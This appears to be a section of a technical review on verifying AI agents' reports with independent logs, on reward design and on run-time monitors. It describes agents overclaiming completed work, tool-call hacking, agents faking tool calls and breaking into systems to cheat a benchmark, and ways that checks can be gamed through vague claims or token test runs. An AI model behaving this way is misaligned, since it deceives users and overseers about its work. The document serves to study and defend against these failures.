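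An outside record is most useful when a checker compares it with the harness's own record. Dai and colleagues did this with a ledger that logs all traffic between the harness and the model, every process started, and every file changed. In one set of runs, they enforced the separation between harness and ledger by confining each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging program and giving it no access to the ledger.

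Comparing the harness's record with the ledger reveals omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and inventions or alterations, which appear only in the record. The ledger exposed all 28 false records that had passed aider's hash chain. In 84 further runs, for which Dai and colleagues had fixed the rules in advance, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for invented or altered text raised no false alarms.

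A record of the traffic with the model is not enough if the harness also gives the model false information. Dai and colleagues built such a case by changing the output of failing tests to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. If the agent then said the tests had passed, it would be accurately reporting what it saw, but the claim would be false. The process side of the ledger still had the tests' real exit status, which exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 unaltered runs.

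In the web-service example, the same kind of record would contain the exit status of `pytest` itself for entry 2, instead of the zero from `echo done`. For entry 3, it would show whether the server process was still running when the agent reported. It could not show how many emails customer B received, because delivery happened on the mail provider's machines.

The ledger also lacks the text of a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. It has only the command's exit status. If a session stops right after the agent's final test run, the missing text is the output of that test run. Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it, so an outsider needs a copy that the operator doesn't control. The model provider may have one. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger exactly.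 An outsider can use those copies to check what the model wrote and what the harness sent it, but not what the commands did.

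## Using log checks in training and at run time

A developer with a trustworthy log can include the verdict on each claim in the score used to train a model. At run time, the developer can also use the verdicts to hold back a doubtful report or return it to the agent for correction.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. To add a log check, the developer has to decide how many points each verdict is worth. Supported claims should earn points and contradicted ones should lose them, but undetermined claims are harder to score because the check returns the same verdict whether the claim is honest or evasive. For example, "I restarted the server" may be an honest report of something the log can't show, while "the server side is taken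 care of" may be a way of avoiding a checkable statement.

These three rules, with made-up numbers, treat undetermined claims differently:

| Verdict | Strict | Lenient | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Contradicted | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Undetermined, and the agent could not have got better evidence | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Undetermined, but another call or more exact wording would have settled it | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |

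The report in the web-service example had four supported claims and four undetermined ones, so it scores 0 under the strict rule. The agent could raise the score to 4 by deleting the undetermined claims, but then the user would hear nothing about the server. Under the lenient rule, the report scores 4 with or without those claims. This rule doesn't penalize honest claims about poorly logged actions, but it doesn't penalize vague claims either. An agent that never ran the tests would lose a point for writing "I ran the tests" but not for writing "testing is in good shape".

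Suppose an agent is choosing between a specific claim and a vague one. Let *p* be the chance that the log supports the specific claim, and assume that otherwise the log contradicts it. If a contradicted claim costs *c* points and an undetermined one scores *u*, the specific claim has the higher expected score when

***p* > (*c* + *u*) / (*c* + 1)**

Under the lenient rule, the threshold is one half. Under the strict rule, it is zero, so the agent does best by making the specific claim however unlikely it is to be true, because the rule penalises a vague claim as much as a contradicted one. The strict rule therefore encourages bluffing as well as penalising honest reports. Under the mixed rule, the threshold is 0.7 for something the agent could have checked.

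The mixed rule needs a checker that can tell whether the agent could have obtained better evidence. The checker can often determine this from the missing record it already identifies for each undetermined claim. The agent loses 0.2 points if that record is a request to port 8080, which it could have made, but nothing if it is the mail provider's delivery log, which it could not access. The agent can also avoid the loss by writing "I ran the start command but did not check the server", which the log supports and the user can act on. The mixed rule looks like the best of the three, though it is an untested illustration.

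The developer also has to combine the scores of separate claims. Adding them up rewards padding with trivial statements such as "I listed the folder". Averaging lets padding dilute a false claim. For example, one contradicted claim among four gives an average of 0.5 under the lenient rule, and adding 16 trivial supported claims would raise it to 0.9. Using only the lowest score prevents both problems, but it favors short reports because each extra claim could lower the score and can never raise it.

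None of these methods discourages agents from leaving things out of their reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the files it had skipped, and a reward based only on explicit claims would encourage other models to do the same. To prevent this, the developer can list what every report must cover, such as files the agent did not read, and score a missing item the same way as a false claim.

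### When most flagged reports are true

These payoffs assume that the checker is right. Maxwell's Epistemic Guard caught 96.15% of the unsupported replies in its live test and also flagged 38.24% of the supported ones. Suppose it had the same rates on 1,000 reports, of which 10% were false:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False reports | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| True reports | 344 | 556 | 900 |
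| All reports | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Only 96 of the 440 flagged reports, or about 22%, are false. In general, if a share *π* of reports is false, and the checker flags a share *r* of false reports and a share *f* of true ones, then

**share of flagged reports that are false = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)**

In the live test, where 43% of the replies were unsupported, 66% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of reports were false, the figure would be 2.5%. So a training programme that succeeds will make its own checker less reliable, because a growing share of the penalties will fall on honest reports. For half the flags to be correct when 10% of reports are false, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 10.7%. (The 38.24% comes from just 34 supported replies. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly 24% to 55%, would put the share of correct flags between 16% and 31%.)

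#### As a reward signal

Honest reports still score better on average. If a report that passes earns 1 point and a flagged one loses *c*, the expected advantage of an honest report over a false one is

**(*r* − *f*)(1 + *c*)**

With *c* = 1, the incentive is 1.92 points with no false alarms and 1.16 points at Epistemic Guard's false-alarm rate, so false alarms remove about 40% of it. If another part of the reward gives more than 1.16 points for a report that only looks finished, the model gets a higher reward by lying.

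Maxwell's false alarms were systematic, so more training data would not average them out. Most came from honest reports of failure, so a model trained against this checker could learn that reporting a failed attempt lowers its score, and stop reporting failures. The rest came from unfamiliar tool names, so the model could also learn to avoid those tools.

#### As a gate that asks for a retry

A false alarm does much less harm when it only leads to a second draft. Of the 1,000 reports, the check would send 440 back to the agent, 344 of them needlessly, and each would take extra time and another model call. Of the reports that passed the first time, 99.3% would be true.

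On a retry, the agent may delete a true claim to pass the check, or repeat an action to create a matching log entry, for example by emailing a customer again. A gate should therefore ask for a corrected report and block calls that change anything while the agent writes it. It should also limit retries, because wording that caused one false alarm will probably cause another.

### Calls made only for the reward

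A developer might avoid judging claims altogether and give points whenever the log contains the right kind of call. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe what can go wrong. They studied research agents that answer questions with search tools, and whose training reward usually has the form

***R* = *λR*(format) + (1 − *λ*)*R*(answer)**

The format term rewards well-formed tool calls, the answer term rewards a correct final answer, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Neither term depends on whether the agent used what the tools returned, so an agent can score well by making correct-looking calls without using the results in its reasoning. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking.

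Ma and colleagues saw signs that an agent was calling tools without using their results when they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. The agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. This is weak evidence on its own, since an agent can prefer one tool and still read its results. A second test gave stronger evidence. When they replaced the text of a tool's result with the single word "content", DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on. A checker that looked only for a search call would have missed the problem, because the agent had made the call. They describe the behaviour as typical, but they illustrate it with one example and give no rate.

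#### The Proof-of-Use reward

Their remedy makes the use of evidence part of the reward:

1. The system gives every item that a tool returns an identifier.
2. After each result, the agent must say whether it was helpful and cite the items it will use.
3. The agent gets +1 for the step if the format is valid, the verdict agrees with the citations and the cited items exist. Otherwise it gets −1.
4. For one randomly chosen step, the training program replaces the cited items with irrelevant text and measures how much the model's probability of saying "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6, and no change earns nothing. If the agent had said "not helpful", the program instead inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
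5. A second model scores how well the cited items support the final answer. This score counts most early in training, and correctness takes over as the agent improves.

The total is the average of the citation score, the score from the swapped evidence and the answer score, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the retrained DeepResearcher, which had the same tools. A language model graded the answers, and the new agent's accuracy was higher on all seven question sets, by 4.2 to 10.6 points. Adding an irrelevant tool also reduced the new agent's score less. On a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. When the new agent received the result "content", it marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

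The accuracy gains are good evidence that the reward helps agents answer questions, but they don't measure honesty. The swap tests only whether the word "helpful" depends on the evidence, so an agent could learn to give the right verdict on each result and still reason from memory.

#### What this implies for log checks

If a developer rewards coding agents for having a `pytest` entry in the log, the agents will learn to produce one. Running `pytest --version`, or running `pytest` in a folder without tests, would earn the reward. The reward has to depend on what the tool returned and on whether the agent's report agrees with it.

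Ma and colleagues limit their claim to retrieval tools because, they say, failures of code tools are usually visible. That seems too optimistic for test runs, since the agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied often ran no tests and still got a success status. The swapping method would be easy to adapt to test runs. In an isolated copy of the project, the training program could change "40 passed" to "2 failed" before the agent reads it. If the agent then reports passing tests without rerunning them, it is not using the result.

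### Writing the rules down: AgentLTL

AgentLTL, the rule language by Elkoussy and Perez, makes it possible to reward the order and arguments of calls as well as their presence. A developer writes each requirement in temporal logic, such as the earlier rule that a test run must follow every edit. Rules can refer to a call's name, arguments and result, to the number of calls, or to every item of some kind, such as every file the agent opened. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

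***C* = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)**

If three rules have weights 4, 2 and 2 and the agent breaks one with weight 2, the score is 0.75. This partial credit is useful in training because a nearly correct attempt scores higher than a hopeless one.

#### Enforcing rules while the agent works

The program can also use the same rules to block a call before it runs. It adds the proposed call to the log so far and checks whether any rule would then be broken no matter what the agent does next. This works for rules like "never push code before running the tests". The program has to wait until the session ends to check "run the tests after every edit", because the agent may still run them later.

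Elkoussy and Perez tried two forms of enforcement with seven models on 12 types of workflow, using artificial arithmetic tools. In the first form, the program blocked an offending call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the two that had scored highest without enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved the most, from 0.596 to 0.867. Answer accuracy rose by only 1.9 points on average.

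In the stricter form, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower this way than with no enforcement, because the agent could not recover once the run had ended. With real tools, ending a run early can also leave a job half done, such as a payment taken for an order that the agent never placed.

#### Training on the compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 examples. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and answer correctness and similarity to a reference log made up a quarter each.

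| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two workflow patterns left out of training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

Accuracy rose by 38.5 points and compliance by 17.5 on the patterns left out of training. On the full benchmark, they rose by 43.8 and 21.3 points, and the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The gains with unfamiliar patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned something about following procedures and did not just memorise sequences. The gains can't all be attributed to the rules, because half of the reward came from the answer and the reference log. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one small model, and it still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

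This kind of reward is unreliable if its rules are wrong. For *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram audited the reference sequences of calls stored with a tool-use benchmark. In 360 of the 945 tasks that his program could verify, the reference contradicted the user's request, for example by naming a different product. Training an agent to match those references would reward it for making the wrong calls.

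Most AgentLTL rules check what the agent did, but one checks what it reported by tracing identifiers, paths and numbers in the final answer back to tool output. An answer that contains none of these satisfies the rule automatically, and so does a refusal. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where certain functions were defined in 16 code repositories, either with no special instructions or with instructions to answer only from retrieved evidence and otherwise refuse. With the stricter prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, mostly because of refusals. Only 3.4% of its answers were both correct and grounded in tool output. Elkoussy and Perez used the rule only for measurement. If it were the only reward, it would have the same weakness as the lenient payoff rule, because an agent could satisfy it by saying nothing specific.

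### OpenAI's fix for o3, and what came after

OpenAI has already had to correct a reward that encouraged false action claims. It traced o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Its remedy, which *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* recounts from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, was to train models on tasks that could not be done and reward them for honestly admitting failure. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

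The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. In their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, they misled 93.6% of the time and explicitly claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time.

This doesn't show that the fix failed. OverclaimBench did not include o3, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. Its tasks were also long but possible, and a model may have learned to admit that a task is impossible but not that it stopped early.

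Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming but tested neither. One is that graders who see only the report can't distinguish finished work from work that looks finished, and may even give a lower score to a report that admits a gap. Giving the grader the log would address this. The other is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then have contained no false claims for a log check to penalise, and the reward would never have distinguished doing the work from only claiming it. In that case the developer also needs longer, more tedious tasks, on which agents do skip work.

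A grader can read the whole session, including the log, and return a single score at the end instead of scoring every step. This makes a log check fairly easy to add to existing training.

But once the score depends on the log, the model has a reason to tamper with it. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to METR's investigation, the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Keeping a record that the agent can't write to is therefore even more important when training on log checks than in ordinary monitoring.

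### False completion claims in system cards

Developers now test their own models for false reports. Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

A single rate from a system card is weak evidence of how accurately a model will report on other work, although comparing two models on the same test is still informative. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's June system card, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both results can be right, because summarising code changes is a different task from reviewing hundreds of files.

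Progress on one measure of honesty doesn't guarantee progress on others, either. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows system-prompt instructions to assert things it knows are false. This differs from overclaiming, where nobody has asked for a false statement. The June figures are also two versions old, since Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November.

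### A monitor that did no better than chance

A run-time gate can appear to work simply because it blocks a lot. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tests a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when a second tool call has failed or had invalid arguments, or when the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The monitor uses no language model and takes about seven millionths of a second per session.

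Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini on 600 tasks with and without the monitor, which withheld 33.5% of the answers. When he graded the answers by text matching, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold accounted for only about four points of the 23-point drop.

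The result was worse when Gurram marked the answers with his validator. The monitor withheld 186 answers on the 475 tasks the validator could verify. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, while 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Part of the shortfall may be chance, because two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of the marks, but there is no sign that the monitor was better than random selection at picking out wrong answers.

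The number check did badly partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The error check did better under text matching, but it depended on the harness leaving out the tools' argument lists. When Gurram added them, malformed calls largely disappeared and the error check fired in only 2.7% of sessions. It also missed valid but wrong arguments, such as Manchester in place of London, because those calls ran normally.

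Random blocking is a useful baseline for any gate. Epistemic Guard flagged 38 of its 60 live replies and caught 25 of the 26 unsupported ones. Flagging 38 at random would have caught about 16, so Epistemic Guard did better than chance, although 13 of its flags were false alarms.
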